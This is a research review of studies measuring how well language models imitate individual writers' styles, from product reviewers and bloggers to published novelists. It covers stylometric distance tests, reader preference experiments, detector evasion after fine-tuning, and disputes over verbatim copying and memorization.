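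Other research also finds more varied vocabulary in model-written text. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared essays on one question from 240 people with 120 essays from four ChatGPT models. The models' essays were more varied on all six measures of lexical diversity, including those that do not depend on length. The two newest models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, were the most varied on most of the length-independent measures. Among the people, neither education nor having English as a first language made a significant difference, so the models were not writing like one of these groups, such as people with doctorates. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports higher type-token ratios for machine-written documents in every dataset it examined, along with a wider choice of synonyms.

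### Varied texts that resemble one another

Chat models are usually criticized for bland, uniform prose, but their prose can also have too much variety, because variety within a text is different from variety across texts. If a model wrote 100 letters using the same 200 different words in each, the collection would be monotonous even though every letter had a varied vocabulary.

Most of the evidence for the monotony comes from comparing texts. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites experiments in which people who used a model's help or ideas wrote essays and stories that were more alike. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared about 8 million words of machine text with the same amount of human text. The human text had about 123,000 different words and the machine text about 46,000. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the machine text and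 870 times in the human text.

The pattern has exceptions. Massaro also examined a memoir written by ChatGPT in 2022, which used "as an AI" 110 times and was more repetitive than an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*. This compares one book by an early model with the work of an accomplished stylist, but it shows that greater variety in short texts may not carry over to long ones. Varied vocabulary also does not imply varied grammar. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that all but one of the models tested used more varied words than human journalists, but every model used less varied sentence constructions.

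Greater variety is even compatible with an averaged voice. Suppose that three writers each have one word for the same idea: the first always writes "big", the second "large" and the third "huge". Each writer's choice has an entropy of zero. A model that used each word a third of the time would have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In general, if pₐ is author a's distribution over words, a blend of authors has at least as much entropy as its members have on average:

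H(Σₐ P(a) × pₐ) ≥ Σₐ P(a) × H(pₐ)

A model that does not consistently imitate one author could use many people's favorite words but repeat none of them often enough to sound like any one person. Alternatively, post-training may teach models to avoid repetition. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Imitations that differ but miss their targets

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) shows that a chat model does not completely ignore the samples or always write in the same way, although the rejections might suggest this. Sawant had Qwen 3, an open model from Alibaba, imitate 50 bloggers. Depending on the method, the model received a neutral summary of a post along with five of the blogger's posts, a written description of their style, or samples combined with style measurements and other people's posts as examples of what to avoid. As a control, it also wrote posts from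 the summary alone.

Sawant measured similarity with LUAR, pooling five posts on each side of a comparison. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Comparison | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Real posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Real posts by different bloggers | 0.626 |
| Imitations and their target, best method | 0.508 |
| Posts from the summary alone and the blogger | 0.484 |
| Imitations of the same blogger | 0.932 |
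| Imitations of different bloggers | 0.858 |

Qwen 3's imitations were less like their targets than random bloggers were like each other. The model did vary its writing according to whom it was imitating, but always within its own style. With LUAR, the AUC was 0.918 for detecting whether two imitations had the same target, but only 0.632, not far above chance, for matching imitations to real bloggers.

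One objection is that LUAR may only be recognizing machine-written text. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, which reports the same experiment, replies that LUAR can distinguish imitations of different bloggers, which it could not do if it detected only machine origin. The reply is sound, but machine origin could still lower every score.

A similarity measure based on 60 function words seemed to show the opposite. Bloggers' real posts scored 0.742 against their own other writing and 0.695 against other people's. Posts that Qwen 3 wrote from the summary alone, with no sample of the blogger's writing, scored 0.741 against the blogger's writing. This is probably because Qwen 3 used function words at close to average rates, which can also produce a small Delta distance without imitation.

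Using another language model as the judge was even less reliable. Sawant had GLM-4, a model from a different company, list five traits of each blogger's style and look for them in the imitations. It found 54% of the traits in imitations based on a written description, but only 43% in the bloggers' real posts. Writing the description and listing the traits are nearly the same task, so the description in effect told the imitator which traits the judge would look for.

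### Evidence that imitation works

In *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, Jemama and Kumar (2025) reached a much more favorable conclusion. They had five open models imitate student essays and tested whether a verification system would accept the imitations as the student's work. When the models had only a statistical profile of the writer, 3% to 7% of the imitations passed. When they had one paragraph from the essay as a sample, 68% to 95% passed, and with two paragraphs, 91% to 100% did. When the models continued the first half of a real essay, at least 97% of the continuations passed.

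Their test is easier to pass than a normal verification test because the system never had to recognize a person across two separate pieces of writing. Their same-author pairs consisted of the first and last 500 words of one essay, and their different-author pairs came from different essays. Two halves of an essay share a subject as well as a writer, so the system could do well by recognizing subjects.

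Its features make this more likely. The system used character n-grams, with content words left unmasked, and embeddings from a general-purpose sentence encoder, which mostly reflect meaning. It was 97.5% accurate on pairs of human texts. When Jemama and Kumar tried a network with only 16 handcrafted style features, it reached 57%, where guessing would give 50%. This gives little reason to think the main system relied on style, though the weak result may reflect those particular features.

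In the one-paragraph condition, the models had to write about a different topic, which makes the high scores harder to attribute to shared subject matter. But an essay on a neighboring topic could still share much of the original's vocabulary. The comparison with the statistical profile doesn't rule this out, because the sample paragraph gave the models both the writer's style and the subject. A better control would supply a paragraph on the same subject by someone else and check whether the result still passed as the target writer's.

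The models' essays also remained more predictable than human writing. GPT-2's perplexity averaged about 16 on the models' essays and 29.5 on the human ones. This is consistent with the finding that chat models use more varied words, because a text can contain many different words, each where a reader would expect it.

Jemama and Kumar's results show that a writing sample can make a model's output much more similar to a particular essay, and that continuing someone's text is easier than composing a new one in their style. The results are weaker evidence that the models captured individual writers. Gupta and Ishihara also note reports that attacks optimized against verification systems are more successful than plain prompting.

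Imitations fool people more easily than they fool most of these systems. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), participants chatted without knowing whether they were talking to a particular person or a model imitating them. The best prompted model passed as the person in 25% of conversations. A small Llama model, fine-tuned on the person's writing and given a memory of personal facts, passed in 44%. Part of that success probably came from the memory rather than the style, because knowing the right facts may matter as much in a conversation as matching the person's style.

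## Six newer models and a hundred product reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara gave a similar task to six newer chat models, all available in January 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They also checked whether the model that imitated best had reproduced the target writers' style or copied their sentences.

An earlier study, *Unveiling Identity Deception in Cybercrime* (Thompson and Ishihara, 2025), had ChatGPT imitate 50 Amazon reviewers. ChatGPT often reused a limited set of words and expressions that differed from the reviewers' own. Version 4 did only modestly better than version 3.5.

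### A hundred consistent reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara started with the 2,144 Amazon reviewers they had used to set their same-author threshold, each of whom had written at least six reviews of about 700 words. Because some people's own reviews don't match one another, they kept only reviewers whose reviews were all within that threshold of one another, then chose the 100 with the smallest average distances. They randomly split six reviews by each person into two groups of three.

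Each group served as the samples for a separate prompt, which asked for a review of 600 to 900 words in the same style, about a type of product that did not appear in those samples. Gupta and Ishihara wrote two versions of the prompt. The simple one told the model to learn the person's writing style and write a new review. The complex one listed what to match (sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone) and forbade copying sentences or phrases. Each model therefore wrote four reviews per person, for a total of 2,400 across the six models and 100 people. The temperature was 0.7, whereas Wang and colleagues used 0 in their experiment.

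### What the distances show

The embedding was LUAR-MUD, the version of LUAR that best separated same-author from different-author pairs in these reviews, with an AUC of 0.96. Across the 2,144 reviewers, the average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two by different people. Two reviews counted as one person's work if the distance between them was below 0.265. If the distances are roughly bell-shaped, about one in ten pairs of real reviews would be misclassified. The 100 selected reviewers were chosen so that every pair of their own reviews fell below the threshold, so for them the only possible error is counting reviews by different people as one person's work. The average distance between reviews in each selected reviewer's set of six was 0.131.

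The table gives the average distance between the imitations and the samples, and the share of imitations that passed as the reviewer's own work.

| Model | Distance, simple prompt | Distance, complex prompt | Passed, simple prompt (%) | Passed, complex prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.305 | 0.296 | 29 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.385 | 0.370 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.448 | 0.450 | 0 | 0 |
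| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.466 | 0.451 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.487 | 0.480 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.447 | 0.532 | 3 | 0 |

Over both prompts, 32.5% of Gemini's imitations passed, compared with 2.5% of Claude's, 1.5% of Grok's and none of the others. Gemini's average distance was 0.300, so its typical imitation failed, but it was closer to the target than a stranger's review would be:

(0.371 − 0.300) ÷ (0.371 − 0.197) = 0.41

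By this measure, Gemini's imitations were about 41% of the way from a stranger's review to one by the same person. Claude's imitations were about as far from their targets as strangers' reviews are from each other, and the other four models' imitations were further away. About one in ten pairs of strangers' reviews passes by mistake, so a randomly chosen customer's review would probably have passed more often than an imitation by any model except Gemini.

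Detailed instructions made little difference except to Grok, which did much worse with them. Zeng and Nini had also found that such instructions made little difference to GPT-4o on emails and tweets.

### Copied sentences

Gemini's results look less impressive once its reviews are set beside the samples. Gupta and Ishihara compared sentences in two ways. The first was the share of characters that match in sequence, where 100% is an exact copy. The second was the Jaccard score, which divides the number of three-word sequences that two sentences share by the number of different sequences in both:

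J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The first sentence has seven three-word sequences and the second has eight. They share five, from "to implement it" to "the hard part", so together they contain 7 + 8 − 5 = 10 different sequences, and the score is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5.

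The next table shows the number of exact matches between generated reviews and samples, and the highest Jaccard score of any sentence, averaged over all reviewers. The last row compares each reviewer's first three reviews with the other three.

| Source | Exact matches, simple prompt | Exact matches, complex prompt | Highest Jaccard score, simple prompt | Highest Jaccard score, complex prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
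| Gemini 3 Pro | 743 | 690 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| GPT 5.2 | 2 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 13 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 34 | 47 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 38 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| The reviewers themselves | 58 | | 0.33 | |

The human figure comes from 900 pairs of reviews, with three reviews compared with three others for each of 100 people. Each model's figure comes from 600 pairs, based on 200 generated reviews with three samples apiece. At the human rate, 600 pairs would produce about 39 exact matches, and Gemini produced 18 to 19 times as many.

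The correction also affects Gupta and Ishihara's conclusion that every model except Gemini reused phrases less than people do. That is true of Claude and the two GPT models, but DeepSeek's rate of exact matches is close to the human rate, as is Grok's under the simple prompt.

Telling the models not to copy almost eliminated exact matches in the reviews by Grok and GPT 5.2 Pro. Gemini's exact matches fell only from 743 to 690, and its near-copies (sentences at least 70% identical to one in the samples) rose from 1,655 to 1,849. Gemini seems to have avoided exact matches mainly by changing a few words. In one case it kept a reviewer's complaint almost word for word but replaced the brand name "Proctor-Silex" with "off-brand torture device".

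A distance score cannot detect this copying, because it depends only on the finished text. A copied sentence has the reviewer's vocabulary, rhythm and punctuation because the reviewer wrote it. If a model returned one of its three samples, its distance from that sample would be zero, closer than any new review by the real person would be.

Gupta and Ishihara did not remove the copied sentences and measure the distances again, so it is uncertain how much of Gemini's success came from copying. Their other results suggest that much of it did. Gemini's imitations were closer to the target when they shared more words with the samples (correlations of about 0.4), but similarity of meaning made no significant difference. Grok's few successes also came under the simple prompt, when it copied more.

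Some copying is legitimate imitation. If a person ends every review by saying they would buy the product again, a good imitation should include that habit. A joke about one appliance is unlikely to recur, but the overlap counts treat the two alike. Comparing each imitation with the reviewer's other three reviews, which the model had not received, would be a simple way to separate them, because only a copied habit would bring the imitation closer to those reviews. Gupta and Ishihara had these reviews but measured the distance only to the samples in the prompt.

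### Which reviewers are easier to imitate

Gupta and Ishihara used Spearman's rank correlation to look for what made some reviewers easier to imitate. It is 1 if two rankings put everyone in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The best predictor was how consistently a person wrote. The further apart a reviewer's six reviews were, the further the imitations were from the samples. The correlation was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude, and between 0.38 and 0.45 for GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and Grok. DeepSeek's was 0.23, which was not statistically significant.

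This makes sense if a model infers style from its samples, because three similar reviews give clearer evidence than three dissimilar ones. But part of the correlation may come from how consistency and success were measured. Gupta and Ishihara used LUAR-MUD for both, and scattered samples are on average further from any given text than tightly grouped samples with the same center. All 100 reviewers were also unusually consistent, so the success rates would probably be lower for typical customers.

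A reviewer's distinctiveness did not predict how well the models imitated them. Gupta and Ishihara measured distinctiveness both as the distance from the center of a person's reviews to the nearest other reviewer and as the average distance to the nearest five. The correlations with imitation distance ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and none was significant.

An averaged voice would have produced a strong positive correlation, because it is closest to ordinary writers and furthest from distinctive ones. The lack of one is weak evidence against an averaged voice, since a test with only 100 reviewers could have missed a modest correlation. The measure would also count two eccentric reviewers as ordinary if they wrote alike, because each would have a close neighbor.

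The result is also compatible with a single voice that lies outside the human range. If a model always wrote in one style unlike any reviewer's, its distance from a person would depend on whether that person's peculiarities made their writing more or less like the model's, so distinctive and ordinary reviewers could be equally hard to imitate. The distances in the first table fit this explanation better than they fit a human average. A text at the center of the reviewers should be closer to a typical reviewer than a random stranger's review is, but most of the models' imitations were further away.

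### Telling the models apart

The imitations also showed signs of which model wrote them. On a two-dimensional map that places texts with similar embeddings near one another, reviews by the GPT models, DeepSeek and Grok mostly lay apart from the human reviews. Claude's reviews formed two clusters, and some lay near their targets. Gemini's overlapped most with the human reviews. The two GPT models' reviews overlapped heavily with each other.

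Gupta and Ishihara then trained classifiers to predict whether a review came from a human or from one of the six models. They kept each reviewer's texts and the imitations of that reviewer together in either the training set or the test set. Classifiers based on word counts, weighted word counts and LUAR-MUD embeddings were each right about 87% of the time. Labeling every review "human" would have been right 20% of the time, since 600 of the 3,000 reviews were human. The classifiers correctly identified more than 95% of the human reviews but less than 74% of Gemini's, which they most often mistook for human.

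All six models imitated the same 100 people. If they had succeeded, it should have been possible to tell from a review whom it imitated, but not which model wrote it. Sawant found something similar on a smaller scale when GLM-4 also imitated ten of the bloggers. Two imitations by the same model had an average similarity of 0.92 for Qwen 3 and 0.84 for GLM-4. Imitations by different models averaged 0.75, and imitations compared with real blog posts averaged 0.45 to 0.49. Each model thus had a recognizable style, but the two models were much closer to each other than to the people they were imitating.

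Part of the 87% may come from typography. Six contractions, including "I've" and "don't", appear twice among the 20 most useful words for the word-count classifier. The classifier probably treated each contraction as two different words because some texts have straight apostrophes and others curly ones. Gupta and Ishihara removed all punctuation except apostrophes before counting words, and they do not mention converting the apostrophes to a single form.

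Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) also had this problem with machine text in *Beyond "AI Language"*. They found eight different characters used as apostrophes in essays by a range of models, and their first search for contractions missed some of them. After they allowed for all eight, the models still differed greatly in how often they used contractions. Given the same prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 per million words and GPT-5.4 Mini about 1,200.

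A classifier could therefore still tell some models apart by their contractions even if every apostrophe were the same. It could also use words such as "Compared", which was the most useful word for recognizing Grok among the reviews, and "great", which was among the best for recognizing humans. Still, the 87% may be too high as a measure of style. Converting all the apostrophes to one character and retraining the classifiers would show whether it is. The imitation distances should be checked the same way, because if LUAR-MUD distinguishes the two characters, a model that used curly apostrophes would seem further from reviewers who typed straight ones.

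Rudnicka and Juzek propose that each model has an idiolect, the linguists' term for one person's habits of expression. They cite an earlier experiment by Rudnicka that used Burrows's Delta to measure the stylistic distance between texts about diabetes. A sample of ChatGPT's texts was 0.92 from ChatGPT's full set and 1.49 from Gemini's. A sample of Gemini's was 0.84 from its own set and 1.45 from ChatGPT's. Those models were writing in their default voices, without being asked to imitate anyone. The product reviews suggest that much of a model's default voice remains when it is asked to imitate someone.

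### Later models and personal letters

Gupta and Ishihara used only English product reviews, one embedding and models that have since been replaced. A test of two later models had more favorable results, though on a different kind of writing.

The texts come from *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), for which 81 people wrote apologies, wedding vows and other texts in which personal style matters. Each person wrote two texts unaided and four with OpenAI's o4-mini, giving it notes on what to say and then editing its drafts to sound like themselves.

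Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the same notes, plus one of the person's unaided texts as a sample. They then used LUAR-MUD to compare each model's text with the person's other unaided text, which the models had not received. AI agents did most of the analysis, and a human reviewed it. The similarities below are averages, and 1 would be a perfect match.

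| Text compared with the unseen text | Similarity |
|---|---|
| o4-mini's draft, written without a sample | 0.498 |
| The same draft after the person edited it | 0.546 |
| Imitation by Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.643 |
| Imitation by GPT-5.5 | 0.649 |
| The person's other unaided text | 0.701 |

The two newer models' imitations closed almost three quarters of the gap between o4-mini's drafts and the person's own writing. In nearly four cases out of five, they were closer to that writing than the person's edited draft was. Copying does not explain this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between an imitation and its sample was 0.07 for Claude and 0.09 for GPT-5.5. The imitations were also compared with a different text, so copying sentences from the sample would not have helped much.

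In the first version of their experiment, Maier and colleagues mistakenly showed the models both unaided texts and then compared the imitations with those same texts. The models' advantage over the edited drafts was 1.18 standard deviations, and it fell to 1.02 when the researchers withheld the second text. Some of the drop may have come from the models having one sample instead of two, but it suggests that Gupta and Ishihara's distances also make the models look somewhat better than they are.

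The results for the letters and the product reviews can't be compared directly because the texts are too different. Claude Opus 4.5 was no closer to its reviewers than a stranger was, while its successor came close to the level of the person's own writing on the letters, but this doesn't show that models learned to imitate ordinary people within a few months. The letters are 100 to 200 words long, and embeddings of short texts are less reliable. Two letters by the same person have an average similarity of 0.701, or a distance of 0.299, which the threshold for product reviews would classify as the work of different people.

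Baumler and colleagues tested how well LUAR-MUD identifies the writers of these texts. Given one unaided text and a candidate text from each of the 81 people, it ranked the right person first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. This was the best result of six embeddings, but LUAR-MUD's scores correlated only weakly (0.24) with people's own sense of whether a text sounded like them.

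Maier and colleagues do not report how similar different participants' letters are to each other, and their result is hard to interpret without that figure. If strangers' letters had an average similarity of 0.60, the models would have closed almost half of the gap between a stranger's letters and the person's own. If the average were 0.65, they would have closed none of it, and might only have learned to write a plausible human apology. The published texts could be used to test this directly, by ranking all 81 people by their similarity to each imitation and checking whether the intended person comes first nearly as often as with real letters, where the rate is 45%.

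## Imitating published novelists by prompt and by fine-tuning

Well-known novelists should be easier for a language model to imitate than product reviewers, because their books are probably in its training data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) searched two pirated collections that feature in lawsuits against AI companies for 81 books by 47 contemporary authors, and found 80 of them. If a model cannot write like one of these authors, it is probably not because it was trained on too little of their prose.

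### Stylometric tests of prompted imitations

*Beyond the surface* (2025) describes a test of how well GPT-4o imitates Ernest Hemingway and Mary Shelley, whose styles contrast sharply. The model wrote 45 texts on themes from the two authors' works, using three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to imitate the author, and a request that included samples of the author's prose. The researchers measured cosine distances over the 1,000 most frequent words, much as Cosine Delta does. They also used a classifier to attribute the texts based on a wider range of features, including n-grams and readability.

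Writing samples brought the imitations closer to the originals, but they still overlapped considerably with GPT-4o's generic prose. The model seems to have moved only part of the way from its default voice toward each author. Qwen 3's imitations of bloggers similarly varied with the target but stayed within the model's own style. Fame evidently did not make Hemingway and Shelley easy to imitate by prompting, although 45 texts and two authors are a small sample.

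*Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts* (Pawłowski and Walkowiak, 2026) is a larger study that used 744 passages from twentieth-century novels by 22 French-language authors, including Marguerite Yourcenar and Mariama Bâ. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, summarized each passage in 500 words and wrote a new story from the summary in the named author's style. Some requests failed, which left 3,255 stories. Pawłowski and Walkowiak then classified every text by the five texts with the most similar word frequencies. The table shows the percentage of texts classified correctly.

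| Frequent words used | Author of a real passage | Author being imitated | Source (human or one of five models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73 | 29 | 82 |
| 500 | 81 | 43 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 68 | 67 |
| 5,000 | 89 | 86 | 42 |

Random guessing would identify the author about 5% of the time and the source about 17% of the time. The 100 most frequent words are mostly function words, and in the imitations they indicated which model had written the text much more clearly than which author it was imitating.

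With a list of 5,000 words, the imitations were almost as easy to attribute as the real passages. Subject matter probably explains much of this, because a list that long includes the names of characters and places. Each novel supplied about ten passages, and each passage led to more than four stories on average, so the texts most similar to an imitation may have been other stories about the same people. The test also compared imitations only with one another, so it shows that imitations of Yourcenar differ from imitations of Bâ, but not that either set resembles the real author's writing.

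Pawłowski and Walkowiak also found by accident how sensitive a model's style is to prompting. Each model's stories formed two clusters, one of stories it had completed at the first request and one of stories it had lengthened after a second request. The clusters had nothing to do with the authors or the plots.

Poets are no easier to imitate from a name alone. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each write 300 poems in the style of Walt Whitman and 300 in the style of William Wordsworth. A classifier with eight features distinguished machine from human writing about as accurately as a large neural network did. Whitman's 300 poems contain about 7,400 different words and GPT-4o's imitations about 6,900. Claude's imitations contain only about 3,300, though their total length is nearly the same as that of Whitman's poems.

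### Trained writers against chat models

These studies all used prompting. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning and had people judge the results. It covers 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood.

The models competed against 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. For each author, writers and models received the same instructions: 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style by doctoral students of literature, and a detailed account of one real passage's content. They had up to 450 words to convey that content in the author's style. Three MFA writers imitated each author, and Chakrabarty and colleagues paired each imitation with one by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, for a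 total of 150 pairs.

The 28 writers also served as expert readers, though never of their own work, and 516 college-educated people served as general readers. None of the readers knew which excerpt in a pair came from a model. In one task, readers chose the better-written excerpt. In the other, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its style and voice.

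Both competitors had to cover the same events, so a model could not win by choosing the author's favorite subjects, and a reader's preference had to depend on how each competitor wrote.

### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If readers choose the model's excerpt with probability p, the odds of choosing the model are p ÷ (1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human are (1 − p) ÷ p. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

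OR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) ÷ p] = [p ÷ (1 − p)]²

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a higher ratio favors the model. The ratio is the square of the model's odds, so it makes the preference look stronger than it is. If readers choose the model 74% of the time, its odds are 0.74 ÷ 0.26, or 2.85, and the human's are 0.35. The ratio is then about 8, although readers choose the model less than three times as often as the human.

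The next table gives the odds ratios and the share of choices that went to the model. The shares for prompting are calculated from the odds ratios with the formula above.

| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: model chosen | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, fidelity to the author | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
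| General readers, fidelity | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

When the models were only prompted, experts thought the human had captured the author's style better in about five cases out of seven. General readers had no clear preference on style but thought the models wrote better. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model on both style and writing quality.

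### Fine-tuning on an author's complete works

For the fine-tuned condition, Chakrabarty and colleagues chose 30 living authors from the original 50 and bought digital editions of their books. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's text. The fine-tuning data excluded the passage that the model would later have to imitate. Each copy generated one new excerpt, which readers compared with the three human excerpts for that author.

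When Chakrabarty and colleagues pooled all the readers, the model won more than half of the fidelity judgments for 29 of the 30 authors. Its median win rate was 83%, and the middle half of the authors fell between 70% and 94%. For quality, the model won more than half of the judgments for 28 authors, with a median of 67%. Twenty-one general readers and only three experts judged each pair, so the pooled figures mostly reflect the general readers. Each author's figure also depends on one generated excerpt, so a poor result may reflect an unlucky sample rather than a style that is hard to imitate.

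In an interview with the University of Michigan School of Information, *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon named Tony Tulathimutte as one author who was hard to imitate. Dhillon explained that Tulathimutte has written few books, which left less text for fine-tuning, and that transgressive humor and internet slang are hard to reproduce without making them generic or tame.

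The first explanation does not fit the overall results well. The amount of training text ranged from two books by Tulathimutte to 22 by Haruki Murakami, but it had almost no relation to how often readers preferred the model and no relation to how much fine-tuning improved on prompting.

The amount of text may still matter despite this result. Chakrabarty and colleagues made one training pass over the books of four prolific authors, including Murakami, and three passes over the other authors' books, which reduced the difference in exposure. The study also used only one excerpt per author, and most win rates were already high, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Even two books contain far more text than the 20 excerpts in the prompt. The result suggests that a few hundred pages are enough to produce a convincing short excerpt, but it doesn't show that a few pages would be enough.

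Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for detectors to identify as machine-written. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% (one of 30) of the fine-tuned ones, and GPTZero's rate fell from 91% to zero. Pangram flagged none of the human excerpts. These rates apply to the detector versions that Chakrabarty and colleagues used, and companies keep updating their detectors.

Some of the change was in the use of clichés. When models were only prompted, experts were less likely to choose excerpts that Pangram rated as more machine-like, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that relationship. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

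### What the readers' choices measure

Readers compared the model's imitations with human imitations, not with unseen writing by the author, so the model could win even if its writing differed greatly from the author's. For example, it would win if its imitation were 40% of the way from a stranger's style to the author's and the human's were only 20%.

People are not necessarily good at imitating novelists. Thompson tried to continue Baum's Oz series, but Stropkay and colleagues could still tell the two writers apart using networks each trained on a single author. Beating an MFA graduate may therefore be a modest achievement by stylometric standards. A more informative test would include a second real passage by the author among the choices and measure how often readers preferred the model's excerpt to it.

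Another difference is that the writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they already knew of the author, whereas the fine-tuned model had trained on the author's complete works. Chakrabarty and colleagues also generated a new excerpt if the model's first one left out some of the required content, and they had the ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the model's output. The comparison is fair for judging whether this process can compete with a hired writer, which matters for the copyright disputes that motivated the study. It is less useful for comparing how well people and models learn a style from the same evidence.

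Readers may also have liked the fine-tuned excerpts because they lacked GPT-4o's default voice. In the prompted condition, experts' judgments of quality and fidelity correlated at 0.64, so a dislike of generic machine prose may have lowered both. After fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.39 and the model's lead among experts was much larger for fidelity than for quality, which suggests that they noticed something of the author and not only better writing. A direct test would be to show readers an excerpt from a model fine-tuned on a different novelist. If they judged it equally faithful to the original author, the improvement would have come mainly from losing the default voice.

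General readers' judgments are harder to interpret because they often disagreed with one another. Their agreement on fidelity was 0.10 in the prompted condition and 0.26 after fine-tuning, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement was 0.58 and 0.54. The general readers' verdict that prompted models matched the MFA writers on style may therefore mean only that many of them could not tell which excerpt was closer.

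Neither group judged the excerpts the way a verification system would. A reader can recognize menace, humor or long sentences, but is unlikely to notice that a writer uses "of" slightly too often. Excerpts of 450 words are also too short to show whether a model can sustain a style for a whole chapter, and they give verification systems little text to analyze.

No one seems to have published a stylometric test of these 30 excerpts. The closest substitute is the test in which Wang and colleagues had EDITORS write from assigned plots. They also found a large advantage for fine-tuning over prompting, though with a different model and public-domain books.

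The advantage may be smaller with current models. The models that lost to the MFA writers all date from 2024, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have since done much better with personal letters, with only one sample in the prompt.

### Verbatim passages after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model could seem faithful to an author because it repeats the author's sentences. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked for this and replaced the few outputs that contained verbatim text from the original passage. The final excerpts scored 0.16 to 0.23 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences on which identical texts score 1, so copying does not explain the readers' preference. The original passage was not in the fine-tuning data, so any verbatim text in the discarded outputs must have come from GPT-4o's earlier training or from the description of the content.

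Liu and colleagues, who include Chakrabarty, investigated this with a nearly identical fine-tuning task. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand summaries into full excerpts. They then generated 100 outputs from each summary of an excerpt from books outside the fine-tuning data. In one condition, they fine-tuned a model on an author's other books and tested it on a new book by the same author. In another, they fine-tuned the models only on Murakami and tested them on books by 32 other authors.

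The main measure, coverage, is the share of a book's words that appear in the outputs as part of a match of at least five consecutive words. It excludes five-word sequences already in the summary.

| Comparison | Average coverage (%) |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated books | 0.9 |
| A book and fine-tuned models' outputs about an unrelated book | 11.1 |
| A book and GPT-4o's outputs before fine-tuning | 7.4 |
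| After fine-tuning on other books by the same author | 35.2 |
| After fine-tuning on Murakami, for books by other authors | 48.5 |

The two conditions used different test books, so the last figure does not mean that fine-tuning on Murakami's novels elicits other authors' text better than fine-tuning on those authors' own books. The test books in the Murakami condition included bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, and coverage was higher for books with more Goodreads ratings (rank correlation 0.70).

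*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that coverage greatly overstates how much the models had memorized. Researchers usually require a match of about 37 words before concluding that a model has reproduced its training data, because five-word matches can easily occur by chance. The summaries also contained the names, events and distinctive words of each excerpt. A capable model could reassemble these into a matching phrase without having memorized it, and 100 outputs per excerpt gave it many chances to do so.

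An example from Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment supports this objection. The original passage from Colson Whitehead's *The Underground Railroad* contains the sentence "Valentine Farm is a delusion". The fine-tuned model's excerpt contains the same five words, but so does the excerpt by one of the MFA writers, who worked from the same content description.

Cooper recommends running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, which the models could not have memorized. Liu and colleagues did not do this, but they did fine-tune GPT-4o on simple machine-generated stories, and its coverage of Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* was still 19.4%. Some of the coverage in the main experiments is therefore probably not evidence of memorization.

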